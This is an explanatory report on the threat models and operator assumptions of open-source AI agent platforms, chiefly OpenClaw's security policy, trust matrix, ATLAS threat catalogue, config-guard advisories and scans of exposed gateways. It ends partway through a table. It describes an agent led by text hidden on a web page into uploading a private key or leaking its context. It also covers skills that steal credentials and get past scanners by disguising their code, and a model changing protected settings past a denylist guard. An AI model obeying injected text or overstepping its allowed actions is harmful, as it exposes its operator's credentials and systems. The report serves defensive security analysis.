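# Threat models and operator assumptions in open-source AI agent platforms

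## What an agent platform can do, and what its threat model records

An agent platform is software that connects a language model to tools, accounts and message channels and carries out the actions the model requests. The operator is the person or team that installs and configures the platform and grants it access. The operator of an open-source platform is often also its user, such as someone who downloads the code, runs it on a laptop or rented server, and links it to their mail, calendar and files.

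OpenClaw, the best known of these platforms, came out in November 2025. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 it had more than 100 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities), five of them critical. A high count may reflect the attention a project gets as much as its weakness. Operators most need to know which attacks the developers undertake to stop and which they must prevent themselves, and the count doesn't show this. Some projects explain it in a threat model, a written account of what they protect, from whom and by what means, and what they leave unprotected, while others give only a line of warning.

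### One turn of a self-hosted agent

Suppose Ana runs an agent on her work laptop, under her own user account. She has connected it to a chat app and stored a token, which works like a password for one service, so the agent can change files in her company's GitHub repository. She types: "Check our supplier's page and update the price list." The steps below follow the execution model that Pirch and colleagues derived from OpenClaw and similar agents.

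1. The message arrives. The gateway, the component that holds the connections to chat services, checks whether the sender may talk to the agent, for instance against a list of approved accounts. Ana controls this input. If she had approved a whole group chat, every member would control it too. So far the message has spent only the right to start a turn.

2. The platform builds the context, which is all the text the model will process. It joins Ana's message to the session history, the agent's long-term memory, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. (A tool is a program the agent can call. A skill is a written description of how to reach some goal with tools, and often a stranger wrote it.) Control is already mixed here: Ana wrote some of this text, skill authors wrote some, and earlier turns left the rest. The platform reads the files with Ana's permissions.

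3. The model asks for the supplier's page. The platform fetches it and appends the text to the same message list that holds Ana's request. Whoever can edit that page controls this input.

4. The model emits another tool call, this time a shell command that edits the price file and uploads the change. A tool call is still only text, so a check at this point can refuse it before anything happens. The model chose the command, but everyone whose words are in the message list had a chance to influence the choice.

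5. The platform runs the command. To the operating system this is one more process belonging to Ana, and unless something confines it, it can read whatever she can read, including private keys that have nothing to do with prices. The authority spent is Ana's account on the laptop.

6. The command presents the stored token, and GitHub accepts the upload because the token is valid. This spends Ana's standing in her company's repository, and GitHub has no means of telling whether she wanted the change.

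7. The platform appends the result to the message list and the loop runs again, until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a step limit. Then a reply goes back to Ana. Pirch and colleagues point out that tool results and intermediate messages can hold sensitive data that the user never sees, and that something harmful can pass into the agent's memory and shape later turns.

An attacker could hide a line on the supplier's page telling the agent to add Ana's private key to the upload. If the model complies, steps 4 to 6 run exactly as before. The attacker needs no account on the laptop, no stolen password and no bug in the code. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a user asks for a summary of a web page and hidden text tells the agent to disclose its context instead.

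### What sets these platforms apart from ordinary server software

A web server also takes in hostile text constantly, but its developers wrote the code that decides which commands run, so an attacker normally has to find a mistake in that code. One such mistake allows SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by ensuring that the database engine can never interpret the typed text as an instruction.

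Language models have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train models to prefer the operator's instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks. David C thinks these measures only make a successful attack less likely, and that full mitigation may never come. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a known class of flaw in which a privileged program makes a request on behalf of somebody less privileged. He says designers should assume that a successful injection can do the worst that the agent's tools allow.

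How bad that is depends on permissions. An administrator normally gives a web server its own account, with access to little beyond its own files. An agent that sorts somebody's mail and edits their documents needs access to both, and the simplest way to provide it is to run the agent under that person's account. Pirch and colleagues found that in many OpenClaw-style agents, the model, tool execution, memory and file access share one trust domain, with no lower layer to enforce rules on them.

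In an agent platform, untrusted text can steer the component that issues commands, and that component acts with the operator's permissions. Either condition alone would be less dangerous. Hidden text can mislead a chatbot that has no tools, but the result is a bad answer. A backup script may hold every permission its owner has, but it runs only the commands its author wrote.

The operator has some control over an agent's permissions, but much less over whether untrusted text steers it. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, though they differed in how they were confined. NemoClaw, for example, starts the whole agent inside a sandbox. David C relays a rule from an online discussion that a model which processes text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Under this rule, Ana's agent would lose the GitHub token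 as soon as it had read the supplier's page, which is safer but would stop it from finishing the job in the same turn. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), with international partners, advises organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks and to enforce strict privilege controls. A platform's developers can make this advice easier to follow, but the people who deploy the agents have to carry it out.

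### The terms, with an example of each

Projects use these words loosely. Here each has one meaning, and Ana's agent supplies the examples.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person or team that installs, configures and grants access to an agent platform | Ana, who installed the agent and stored the token |
| Threat model | A written account of what a project protects, from whom, by what means, and what it leaves unprotected | The developers write that they keep strangers from starting a turn, and that they do not protect the laptop from a misled model |
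| Trust boundary | A point where data or control passes between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust | The supplier's text crosses one when it joins Ana's request in the message list |
| Operator assumption | A condition the operator must keep true for the project's security claims to hold | Nobody but Ana can write to the agent's configuration folder |
| Prompt injection | Text from an untrusted source that makes the model follow the source's instructions instead of the operator's | A hidden line on the page gets the model to upload Ana's private key |
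| Sandbox | An environment enforced outside the model that limits which files, networks and processes a command can reach | The command runs in a container that holds the price file and no keys |
| Guardrail | A check that reduces mistakes or misuse, with no claim that it stops a determined attacker | A filter holds back one well-known deletion command, and a reworded deletion gets through |
| Claimed property | A security promise precise enough that a report can show it broken | No sender outside the approved list can start a turn |
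| Disclaimed property | A protection the project says in writing that it does not provide | The developers write that they do not prevent prompt injection from web pages |
| Known limitation | A published weakness or gap in the current version, whether or not anyone plans a fix | The current version keeps the token in an unencrypted file |
| Accepted risk | A known limitation the project has decided not to remove, with its reasons | The developers let the agent's process read the token, because it could not upload changes otherwise |

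People most often confuse the sandbox with the guardrail, which differ in what enforces them. OpenClaw-style agents keep much of their safety guidance in text files that go into the model's context. Pirch and colleagues note that only the model applies this guidance, so later text can override it. A sandbox restricts the agent regardless of the model's output, but only on the routes it covers. IronClaw, another agent in their comparison, runs tools inside a restricted WebAssembly environment when it calls them directly, but not when it reaches them through an MCP server (a separate program that offers tools over a standard protocol).

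Prompt injection is different from a boundary bypass, which is an attack that gets past an authentication, policy or sandbox check the project says it enforces. If the hidden line makes the model run a command that Ana's settings allow, the attack is only prompt injection. It also becomes a boundary bypass if the command then breaks out of its container. A project can consistently treat a bypass as a vulnerability and prompt injection alone as expected behaviour, provided it has told its operators so.

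Claimed properties usually come with conditions, and a condition that the operator must meet is also an operator assumption. Apache Magpie (2026), a framework of agent skills for software maintainers, promises that every state-changing action waits for the operator's explicit confirmation, provided that confirmation prompts are switched on. If the operator turns on automatic approval, the promise no longer applies, even though the software is working as designed.

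### What a threat model makes explicit

W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the consortium that develops web standards, is a convenient reference for what a threat model generally contains. The consortium's Security Interest Group has endorsed the draft, but W3C itself has not. The guide is about web specifications, but it also fits agent platforms well, because in both cases one group writes the design and other people deploy it in places the designers never see.

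W3C asks a group to state what it is specifying, who may use it or be affected by it, what can go wrong and what harm could result, how the group addresses each threat and where it has documented the response, and whether the analysis is good enough for the current stage. The written result should also state the assumptions, the responsibilities left to other actors, and any residual risk.

A group can respond to a threat by eliminating it, reducing it, transferring it to somebody else, or accepting it. Transfer matters most for an agent platform because so much of the security depends on the operator. When a group transfers a threat, W3C says the document should name who is expected to handle it and state the assumption that makes the transfer reasonable. "Users should take care with untrusted content" does not meet this requirement, but "The operator runs the agent under an account that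 holds no other credentials, because we do not confine shell commands" does, and Ana could see at once from it that her laptop does not qualify.

W3C treats assumptions as possible sources of threats and tests them by asking what happens if one is false. It also distinguishes ruling a threat out of scope from responding to it. Ruling it out of scope limits the analysis, but the threat remains for whoever runs the software. A threat that remains after the responses, or after a transfer, belongs in the document if it matters to the people who deploy the system.

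W3C's advice on attackers conflicts with what software projects do. Its worked example leaves attackers out because assumptions about their limits can hide vulnerabilities nobody foresaw. Apache Groovy's *Threat model*, for a programming language, instead gives a closed list of attacker capabilities, and a report that needs a capability not on the list falls outside the model. A closed list lets maintainers settle reports quickly and consistently, which busy projects need. But it covers only the capabilities its writers thought of, so W3C's concern has some force for agents, where new methods of attack keep appearing.

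*Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) argues that a project needs to publish its threat model even if its code is public. Deriving a complete threat model from source code is a major undertaking even for experts, and the code leaves out some of what matters, such as operating procedures. The paper adds that misunderstandings about who is responsible for what are a common point of vulnerability. It is a position paper that supports its case with precedents but does not test it. The argument from operating procedures looks especially strong for agent platforms, because Ana could not learn from the source code whether the developers expected her to use a separate machine.

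### Four documents that are easy to confuse

A threat model describes what the project protects and what it does not. A vulnerability-reporting policy, usually a file called SECURITY.md, explains where to report a flaw and what happens after that. A hardening guide lists settings and steps that an operator can use to make an installation safer. A list of limitations records specific weaknesses or gaps.

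The threat model, security policy and hardening guide depend on one another. Groovy's maintainers use the threat model to judge whether a report is valid, meaning that it shows a violation of a property the project provides in a default configuration. They then handle valid reports privately under SECURITY.md. Most of the properties Magpie claims depend on the operator having completed a separate secure-setup guide. If a threat model doesn't link its properties to the hardening guide in this way, an operator who skips a step cannot tell which protection has been lost.

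A list of limitations has a similar weakness on its own, because cases eventually come up that are not on it. *Not a security issue* (2026), a blog post on how scanning tools use such files, describes how the data-transfer tool curl handles this well. Curl's policy lists sixteen categories of problem that do not count as security issues, with a paragraph of reasoning for each. An AI-assisted scanner found a real crash in curl and built a 150,000-line configuration file to trigger it, but filed the result as an ordinary bug because the attack required a user to run curl with an attacker's settings, which the policy excludes. The post attributes this to the reasoning, which lets readers apply the rule to cases that are not on the list. It describes an exclusion list as the threat model restated as concrete cases, and notes that most maintainers write the exclusions first, as bad reports come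 in, and the model later.

A file's name is a poor guide to whether it contains a threat model. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, puts a full threat model in SECURITY.md, and Kohnfelder and Shostack accept a security operations guide or a set of bug-bounty rules as a threat model if it has the necessary content. But many SECURITY.md files contain little more than a contact address. Such a file is useful, but Ana could not learn from it whether her private key is safe from the supplier's web page.

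The documents of the agent projects that follow range from numbered promises to a single line of warning. This report compares them by whom each project trusts, what it promises, what it disclaims, and what the operator must do.

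## OpenClaw: how its written assumptions grew and changed in 2026

OpenClaw's maintainers began 2026 with one page of security advice. By autumn they also had a long reporting policy, a page on trust and a catalogue of threats, and these contradict one another in a few places. Mirrors of the project's repository preserve older versions of the files, which show what an operator could have known at each stage.

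### January: advice without promises

OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) dates from 15 January, when the software was still called Clawdbot. In it, the maintainers wrote that no setup is "perfectly secure" and asked operators to be deliberate about who can talk to the bot, where it may act and what it can touch.

Most of the page is a hardening guide. By default, a stranger who messages the bot gets a pairing code, and the bot ignores the message until the operator approves the code. The gateway listens only on the loopback address, which other machines cannot reach. The maintainers also described their early mishaps. On the first day, a friendly tester asked the agent to run `find ~`, which lists everything in the user's home directory, and the agent posted the whole listing in a group chat.

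OpenClaw's documentation described several weaknesses. If an operator had skipped the setup wizard, the gateway might have no authentication, and any program on the machine could then connect and rewrite the configuration. The documentation described prompt injection as "not solved". It also advised operators to install plugins only from sources they trust, because plugins run inside the gateway's own process.

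Ana could learn from all this which settings to tighten, but not which failures the maintainers would accept as bugs. If a colleague with access to her gateway had read her conversations with the agent, she could not have told from the page whether the colleague had found a flaw or used the software as intended. A half-joking ranking of trust near the end of the page runs from the owner down to strangers, but no level has any consequence attached to it.

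### February and March: from three exclusions to a list of trusted parties

OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026), the SECURITY.md of 8 February, is 2.3 KiB long. Operators could now see what the maintainers would refuse to treat as a vulnerability. The three lines under "Out of Scope" are public internet exposure, using OpenClaw in ways the documentation advises against, and prompt injection attacks.

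The exclusion of internet exposure is easy to act on, because the same file says that the web interface is for local use only and is not hardened for public exposure. A later section covers whether operators did act on it. The exclusion of use against the documentation's advice is much harder to apply. It covers every recommendation in the documentation, so operators would have to read every page to know what is excluded, and the scope shifts whenever someone edits a page. The exclusion of prompt injection is too broad. An attack can begin with hidden text on a web page and end with a breakout from a container, and the February wording does not make clear whether the maintainers would consider the breakout in scope.

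They then began to write down what they assumed about the machine and the people with access to it. An intermediate version of OpenClaw's policy has these assumptions:

- The host lies inside a trusted operating-system and administrator boundary.
- Anyone who can modify `~/.openclaw`, the folder with the configuration and state, is effectively a trusted operator.
- People who do not trust one another should not share a gateway.
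- Anyone who authenticates to the gateway is a trusted operator.

A fourth exclusion went with them, for deployments where mutually untrusted operators share one gateway host and configuration.

These are operator assumptions in the strict sense, and Ana can check each one. If her brother has a laptop account that can write to that folder, OpenClaw treats him as an operator too. Another early version, OpenClaw (2026), covers the case of the curious colleague. It states that it is expected that one operator can view another's data on the same gateway.

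OpenClaw's maintainers added one assumption that fits badly with the rest. They declared the agent's memory files to be trusted operator state, reasoning that anyone who can edit them has already crossed the operator boundary. But Pirch and colleagues noted that harmful text can also reach the memory during a turn, without any person editing a file. Under this rule, that text is as trusted as something Ana wrote herself.

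OpenClaw's *Security Policy* soon reached 14 KiB, about six times its February length. It no longer excluded prompt injection outright, only attacks that used prompt injection "without a policy/auth/sandbox boundary bypass". The maintainers also wrote that the model is not a trusted principal (a principal is a party whose requests carry authority), and that operators should assume injected text can manipulate it. They added that sandbox mode is off by default, which the February file had not mentioned, so commands run on the host unless the operator turns it on.

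By March OpenClaw's maintainers had added that installing a plugin gives it the same trust as any local code on the gateway host. Under this rule, harm done by a plugin the operator has installed is not by itself a vulnerability. In January the maintainers had advised operators to be careful with plugins, and in March they made operators responsible for the harm if they choose badly.

The maintainers seem to have written much of this file in response to bad reports. They ask for a working reproduction, citing the volume of AI-generated scanner findings, and list patterns that people often report in error. This is common, as *Not a security issue* noted, but it makes the file harder for operators to use, because much of it addresses people who file reports. Ana has to infer from "we will close this report" that she must prevent the problem herself.

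### From one user to a team whose members trust each other

The March policy described a "personal assistant" with one trusted operator, and OpenClaw's security page still used this wording in May. Both texts already allowed a company agent, provided that its users belonged to the same trust boundary and used it only for business. The May page said such a company should run the agent on a dedicated machine, under a dedicated system account, with no personal accounts signed in.

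By September OpenClaw's maintainers had moved this exception from a paragraph further down the page into the definition. The guidance now assumes one trusted boundary per gateway, which can be a single operator or a team of any size whose members trust each other. Group chats and multi-user operation are supported inside that boundary.

The wording doesn't specify how much trust a team needs, but OpenClaw's *Security trust model* implies an answer. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them. By default, if the agent runs outside a sandbox, it can list, read and search every session on the gateway, including other people's transcripts. Named operator roles limit what each teammate's connection can do, but the maintainers class them as collaboration guardrails, not isolation.

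So each team member should be willing to let every other member steer an agent that can run commands on the machine, and to let them read their conversations with it. Many teams that get on well probably wouldn't meet that condition. Even when colleagues trust each other, their agents may read untrusted content, and a hostile web page that takes control of one member's agent can access everyone's transcripts.

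### The trust-model page today

The current page has a nine-row matrix that lists each control, its meaning, and a common misreading. The misreadings often resemble the first line of a mistaken bug report.

One row covers the session key, which OpenClaw composes from the agent, the channel and the other person, and uses to route each message to the right conversation. People misread the key as an authorisation boundary, as if knowing it entitled someone to the conversation. The maintainers define it as a routing selector, not an authorisation token. For example, if Ben and Ana both have operator access to the same gateway, Ben can request Ana's chat history under her session key and get it. The gateway checks Ben's credentials, confirms that he is an operator, and uses the key only to find the conversation. This shows that one operator can read another's sessions, which the maintainers already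 state publicly.

According to the row for prompt and content guardrails, they reduce the risk of model abuse, and it is a misreading to treat prompt injection alone as proof of an authentication bypass. If hidden text on the supplier's page got the model to upload Ana's private key with a permitted command, the maintainers would close a report of it because no check had failed.

Another row of the matrix covers nodes, which are additional devices, such as a Mac, on which the gateway can run commands. The matrix describes pairing a node as operator-level remote execution. If Ana pairs her home computer with the gateway on her work laptop, anyone who passes the gateway's authentication can also run commands on the home computer, within the gateway's command policy and the home computer's own approval settings. It is a misreading to expect OpenClaw to treat these commands as if they came from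 an untrusted user. Ana can read the row as a warning that a break-in on her laptop may spread to her home computer.

The list below the matrix names ten kinds of finding that the maintainers close without action. Eight were already on the list in May, including prompt injection that doesn't bypass anything, complaints that a gateway fails to separate hostile users, and reports that mistake the session key for an access token.

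The two newer entries concern behaviour that is on by default, and the maintainers explained both at some length. One covers the automatic approval of new nodes over SSH, a protocol for logging in to another machine. The gateway logs in to the device, reads back its identity, and approves it only if the device key exactly matches the pending request. Operators can judge from this whether the feature suits their networks, and researchers can see that an approval without a matching key would be a real flaw. Several of OpenClaw's exclusions are still a single line, whereas curl's maintainers give reasons for every exclusion.

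According to the same page, shell commands run on the host without an approval prompt in the default setup for a trusted single operator. The maintainers call this "intentional UX" and not a vulnerability by itself. Operators can turn prompts on, but the maintainers treat approvals as guardrails and recommend sandboxing and separate hosts for a strong boundary. An approval covers the exact request and, where OpenClaw can identify it, the local file involved, but it doesn't cover every way an interpreter can load more code. Ana might approve a Python script without knowing that it imports a second file, which the model has altered.

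In May they also offered a stricter configuration for operators to copy, which denies shell execution, limits the agent to messaging tools and keeps the gateway local. It is a sensible starting point, but Ana's agent would no longer be able to edit her price list.

Since January the maintainers have kept the same priorities: identity first, scope next, model last. The operator decides who can talk to the bot, then where it can act, and finally assumes that somebody will manipulate the model and limits the damage. The reasoning is sound but limited. Ordinary code can check a sender against a list or refuse a tool, but nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to a given text.

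But identity checks protect less than their place in the order suggests. The supplier's web page was never subject to one, because Ana's agent fetched the page itself. Even in chats, the default described on the May page lets quoted replies and thread history from people outside the allowlist reach the model. Only limiting scope helps against text like this, and the default lets commands run on the host without a prompt, which leaves the agent's scope as wide as the operator's own account. This default conflicts with the maintainers' advice that operators limit the damage a manipulated model can do.

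### The threat catalogue

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. OpenClaw's community used ATLAS categories to build the platform's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a catalogue separate from the trust-model page. MITRE also investigated OpenClaw itself. In February, MITRE (2026) reported that the most dangerous exploits on such platforms may be abuses of trust, configuration and autonomy, not only low-level bugs. OpenClaw's maintainers had similarly written in January that most failures happen because someone messaged the bot and it did what they asked.

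The catalogue divides the system at five trust boundaries. Other official pages qualify several of them.

| Trust boundary | Controls in the catalogue | What the controls leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Channel access | Pairing codes, lists of approved senders, gateway authentication | Everyone who gets in shares the agent's authority to use tools |
| Session isolation | Session keys, tool policies for each agent, transcript logs | The key only routes messages, and unsandboxed agents can read all sessions by default |
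| Tool execution | Docker sandbox or approvals on the host, blocking of requests to internal network addresses | Sandboxing is optional, and approval prompts are off by default |
| External content | Random markers around fetched text, with a security notice | The model may ignore the notice |
| Supply chain | Scans and reviews of published skills, a minimum account age | An installed skill has the agent's privileges |

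All five count as trust boundaries, but OpenClaw does not enforce separation at every one. The trust-model page describes two sessions on one gateway as being inside a single boundary.

The catalogue describes 22 threats and ranks 13 of them by likelihood and impact. Direct prompt injection, malicious skills and credential theft by skills rank highest. The ranking is rough, since credential theft is ranked critical and unauthorised command execution only high, although both have medium likelihood and critical impact. The page doesn't explain the difference, and the 13 rows have not changed since February. Operators can use the rows as a list of the maintainers' concerns, but not as measurements.

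One of the catalogue's attack chains ends in the theft of credentials through a skill. Suppose Ana wants a skill that reformats price lists.

1. An attacker publishes one on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for skills, and hides code in it that collects credentials. ClawHub requires a GitHub account at least 14 days old, so the attacker needs an older account or two weeks' patience.

2. The skill goes through ClawHub's checks, which include a scanner for suspicious code patterns, a review by a language model and a scan by the malware service VirusTotal. The attacker disguises the code with lookalike characters or unusual encodings, or has the skill load the harmful part later. OpenClaw's *Defense evasion (AML.TA0007)* puts the remaining risk at medium, because new forms of disguise can still get through. The model's review and the VirusTotal scan also depend on somebody having supplied the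 necessary keys and settings.

3. Ana installs the skill. Its code reads environment variables and configuration files, and finds her GitHub token. OpenClaw's *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)* rates the remaining risk as critical, since skills run with the agent's privileges.

The attacker never had to mislead the model or get past a check on Ana's laptop. The maintainers admit in the catalogue that no runtime sandbox separates an installed skill from the agent's own privileges. Because of this known limitation, any skill Ana installs can use the agent's privileges.

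The February catalogue, OpenClaw (2026), already recommended a sandbox for skills and marked it as immediate. The marketplace checks have improved since then. In February the pattern filter looked only at names, summaries and other descriptive data, and the maintainers rated it as easily bypassed. The current scanner reads the code itself. Better checks make Ana less likely to come across a malicious skill, but they do not confine one that she has installed.

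### Where the documents disagree

In February the first catalogue had an "Out of Scope" heading, followed by a statement that nothing was explicitly out of scope. The SECURITY.md from the same commit had three exclusions. These can both be true if scope means the threats the writers analyse in the catalogue, and the reports the maintainers accept in SECURITY.md. The catalogue did analyse prompt injection, and ranked it at the top. But neither file explained the two meanings of scope, and an operator who read only the catalogue could easily have concluded that the maintainers took responsibility for everything in it.

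The maintainers have since fixed this. The current catalogue refers readers to SECURITY.md for the authoritative rules on which vulnerability reports are in scope. In a July copy of the catalogue, OpenClaw's entry for direct prompt injection lists the residual risk as critical and reports as out of scope unless they show a boundary bypass. Ana can see from this entry that the maintainers consider the threat severe and leave most of it for her to handle.

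The same rewrite created a new contradiction. The February diagram offered "Docker sandbox OR Host" and named no default. Elsewhere in that version, the writers recommended making the sandbox the default, which implies that it wasn't already. OpenClaw's site still carried the February catalogue in late May, but by July the diagram read "Docker sandbox (default)", and it still does.

The other documents instead suggest that sandboxing is off by default. Copies of SECURITY.md from the spring list sandbox mode as off by default. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, from May, describes sandboxing as optional, with tools running on the host when it is off. The documentation shipped with release 2026.6.9 has the same wording, and the current trust-model page describes unprompted commands on the host as the default for a single operator. It is safer for an operator to assume that her agent is not sandboxed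 until she has checked the setting.

The label may refer only to the default type of sandbox. OpenClaw Playbook, a commercial guide, reports that, according to the documentation, Docker is the default once an operator has switched sandboxing on and chosen no other type. The settings have also been confusing. In March the setting for where commands run defaulted to `sandbox`, but commands still ran on the host when sandbox mode was off. By May the default had become `auto`, and the project's audit command checked for operators who still expected the old default to sandbox their commands. Someone who looks only at the diagram will still conclude that a container separates the model from their files.

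In another of the catalogue's attack chains, the attacker injects a prompt, bypasses command approval, and then executes commands. The default settings don't require approval, so the attacker can skip the second step.

### How the model could change protected settings

OpenClaw lets an agent change some of its own configuration through a tool named `gateway`, which is available only to the owner. The operations `config.apply` and `config.patch` save the changes, which survive a restart. Before they save anything, a guard checks whether the model may change those settings.

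The GitHub Advisory Database (2026) published advisory GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, on 5 May. According to the advisory, the guard relied on a denylist, a list of protected settings that the maintainers kept by hand, and the model could write to any setting not on it. OpenClaw's configuration grew faster than the list did, and the model could still change sensitive settings that nobody had added.

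On Ana's laptop, hidden text on the supplier's page could have led the model to call `config.patch` and set a proxy, a server that relays the agent's network traffic. The guard would have allowed the change because the proxy setting wasn't on its list. From then on, the agent would have sent traffic through the attacker's server, even after a restart and in conversations unrelated to the supplier. According to the advisory, the affected settings included those for proxies, command execution, credential forwarding and the operator's own policy controls.

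The maintainers had already tried to fix the denylist. *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), an advisory of 25 April, records that the guard had missed sandbox policy, plugin activation and gateway authentication, among other settings. Release 2026.4.20 protected them, and release 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist. The guard now lets the model change only a narrow set of prompt and model settings and the rules for when the bot responds to a mention. A new sensitive setting is therefore protected even if its developer forgets to update the guard.

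Under the policy's other rules, this might not have counted as a vulnerability. Only the owner has access to the tool, OpenClaw trusts its operators, and the maintainers close reports of users doing only what they are authorised to do. If the model's requests counted as Ana's, a configuration change by the model would count as Ana changing her own configuration.

The statement that the model is not a trusted principal rules out this argument, and the advisory explicitly relies on it. The entry point belongs to the owner, but the model does not have the owner's standing, and the guard is the boundary between owner and model for saved configuration. A change that gets past the guard is therefore a boundary bypass. Under the February wording, the maintainers could have dismissed the same report because the attack starts with prompt injection, which the file excluded without qualification.

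The written model was less useful for judging severity. The May advisory rated its flaw as high, although only the owner could use the tool. The April advisory rated a very similar flaw as medium, noting that it was not a remote compromise by an unauthenticated attacker.

In the summer, the maintainers again distinguished between the model and the operator. *message.action forwarding could send Gateway credentials to model-supplied loopback URLs*, which the GitLab Advisory Database (2026) lists under 2 July, describes how OpenClaw could send the gateway's credentials to a local address chosen by the model. According to the advisory, the trusted-operator model is unchanged, so operators and installed plugins remain trusted unless an attack crosses a separate boundary.

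The allowlist protects less than it may appear to. In a default installation, the model can run shell commands under Ana's account, which can normally write to `~/.openclaw/openclaw.json`. A misled model could presumably edit the file directly without calling the guarded tool. That would expose a tension in the policy, under which anyone who can modify the file is a trusted operator but the model is not. The guard is most useful to operators who have restricted or removed the shell but kept the `gateway` tool.

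The catalogue does not yet reflect these cases. In OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)*, the entry on configuration tampering lists file permissions as the only current mitigation and rates the remaining risk as medium because the attack "requires local access". An attacker using the April and May flaws would not have needed a login on the machine, because the model was already running there with access to the settings.

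## Whether operators kept to the written assumptions: OpenClaw and Ray

OpenClaw's maintainers tell operators to keep the gateway off the public internet, and since February 2026 they have rejected vulnerability reports that depend on such exposure. Of all their assumptions, this is the easiest to test from outside, because anyone can scan the internet for exposed gateways. A scan can't show, for example, who has write access to an operator's configuration folder.

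### What the scans counted

Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet, tracked OpenClaw's sudden spread in January. Its *OpenClaw in the Wild* counts 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January, up from around 1,000 less than a week before. Censys searched for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", after the project's two earlier names. A match means that a machine sent the control panel's page to an unknown scanner.

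These installations did not follow the local-only default or the documentation, which recommended an SSH tunnel for remote access. Operators could read that advice in January, but the formal exclusion came a week after the count.

Censys researchers found more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw panels, according to Sabin's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026). This is the latest figure, from the annual report that Censys (2026) released on 14 October with totals for July. Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) gives earlier Censys counts of two panels on 11 January, six days after the first release that had a panel, and 85,478 on 7 April.

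Other scans produced different counts. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports more than 30,000 instances from scans by the security company Bitsight. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, had found more than 135,000 by 12 February. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes a security blog's own query of Censys data at the end of March in enough detail for others to repeat it.

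| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Result | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Pages with one of two panel titles |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Over 30,000 | Instances seen during the period |
| By 12 February | SecurityScorecard | Over 135,000 | Internet-facing instances |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, with Censys data | 63,070 | Services on four ports that Censys identified as OpenClaw |
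| 7 April | Censys | 85,478 | Exposed panels |
| July | Censys | Over 54,000 | Exposed panels |

The two counts from Censys data, taken a week apart in late March and early April, differ by more than 22,000. Growth may explain some of the difference, but the queries probably differed too. For the same weeks, *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a classification of AI agents, repeats reports of more than 500,000 internet-facing instances. The unit also varies between instances and IP addresses. An early SecurityScorecard count, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, found 40,214 instances on 28,663 IP addresses.

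So it is risky to infer a trend by comparing counts from different scanners, as CyberDesserts does when it sets SecurityScorecard's 135,000 against its own 63,070 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53%. The fall in Censys's figures between April and July is better evidence of a decline, provided Censys counted the same way both times. CyberDesserts is right, though, that closing a port changes who can reach an agent but not the agent's permissions.

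None of the scans can measure the share of operators who broke the rule, because a scanner can't detect a gateway that listens only locally. They do show that tens of thousands of gateways were reachable months after the maintainers had ruled out such deployments.

### Why a reachable gateway may still be locked

The gateway serves the panel's web page before authenticating the visitor, so a scanner can find a panel without logging in. Reading a conversation or sending the agent a message normally also requires a token. Censys found that most of the instances it could open still required one. Sabin likewise notes that the October findings do not establish whether the deployments are open to attack.

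A host can announce a service without exposing it. Modat's *moldbot unmasked* examined 1,487 hosts that advertised the software over mDNS, a protocol devices use to announce their services, normally to others on the local network. On 28 January, outsiders could open a control panel through the announced ports on only 88 of these hosts, about 6%.

Even when it requires a token, a gateway on the public internet is less secure than a local one, because the token may be all that keeps strangers out. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes how attackers could steal the token through CVE-2026-25253. In the paper's account, the victim clicks a malicious link, and the browser connects to a gateway the attacker controls and sends it the token. The thief could then use Ana's token from anywhere if her gateway is on the internet, but would need another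 way in if only her laptop can reach it.

According to the same paper, the gateway by default exempted loopback connections from strict authentication. This is convenient when only local programs can connect. But some operators run a proxy on the same machine to forward outside requests, which then reach the gateway from the loopback address. Unless the gateway recognises the proxy, it may treat those requests as local.

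Operators do not always intend the exposure. *ASTELD* lists Docker misconfiguration, cloud deployment and explicit user choice as causes but does not say how common each is. In Docker, a program that listens only on a container's loopback address cannot be reached through a published port, so the operator makes it listen on all of the container's addresses. Docker then publishes the port on all of the host's addresses by default. On a rented server with no firewall, this can put the panel on the internet even if the operator only wanted to open it from the same machine.

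### Failures in the software's own checks

Operators can meet every written condition and still be compromised if the checks that depend on those conditions are faulty. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) studied 470 security advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by mid-February, another 150 followed by the end of the month, and 247 came in March and April.

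The paper assigns each advisory to the architectural layer where the vulnerable operation takes place. It also maps the layers to stages of an attack, from first access to final damage.

| Layer | What happens there | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | The gateway authenticates clients and limits their requests | 121 | 25.7% |
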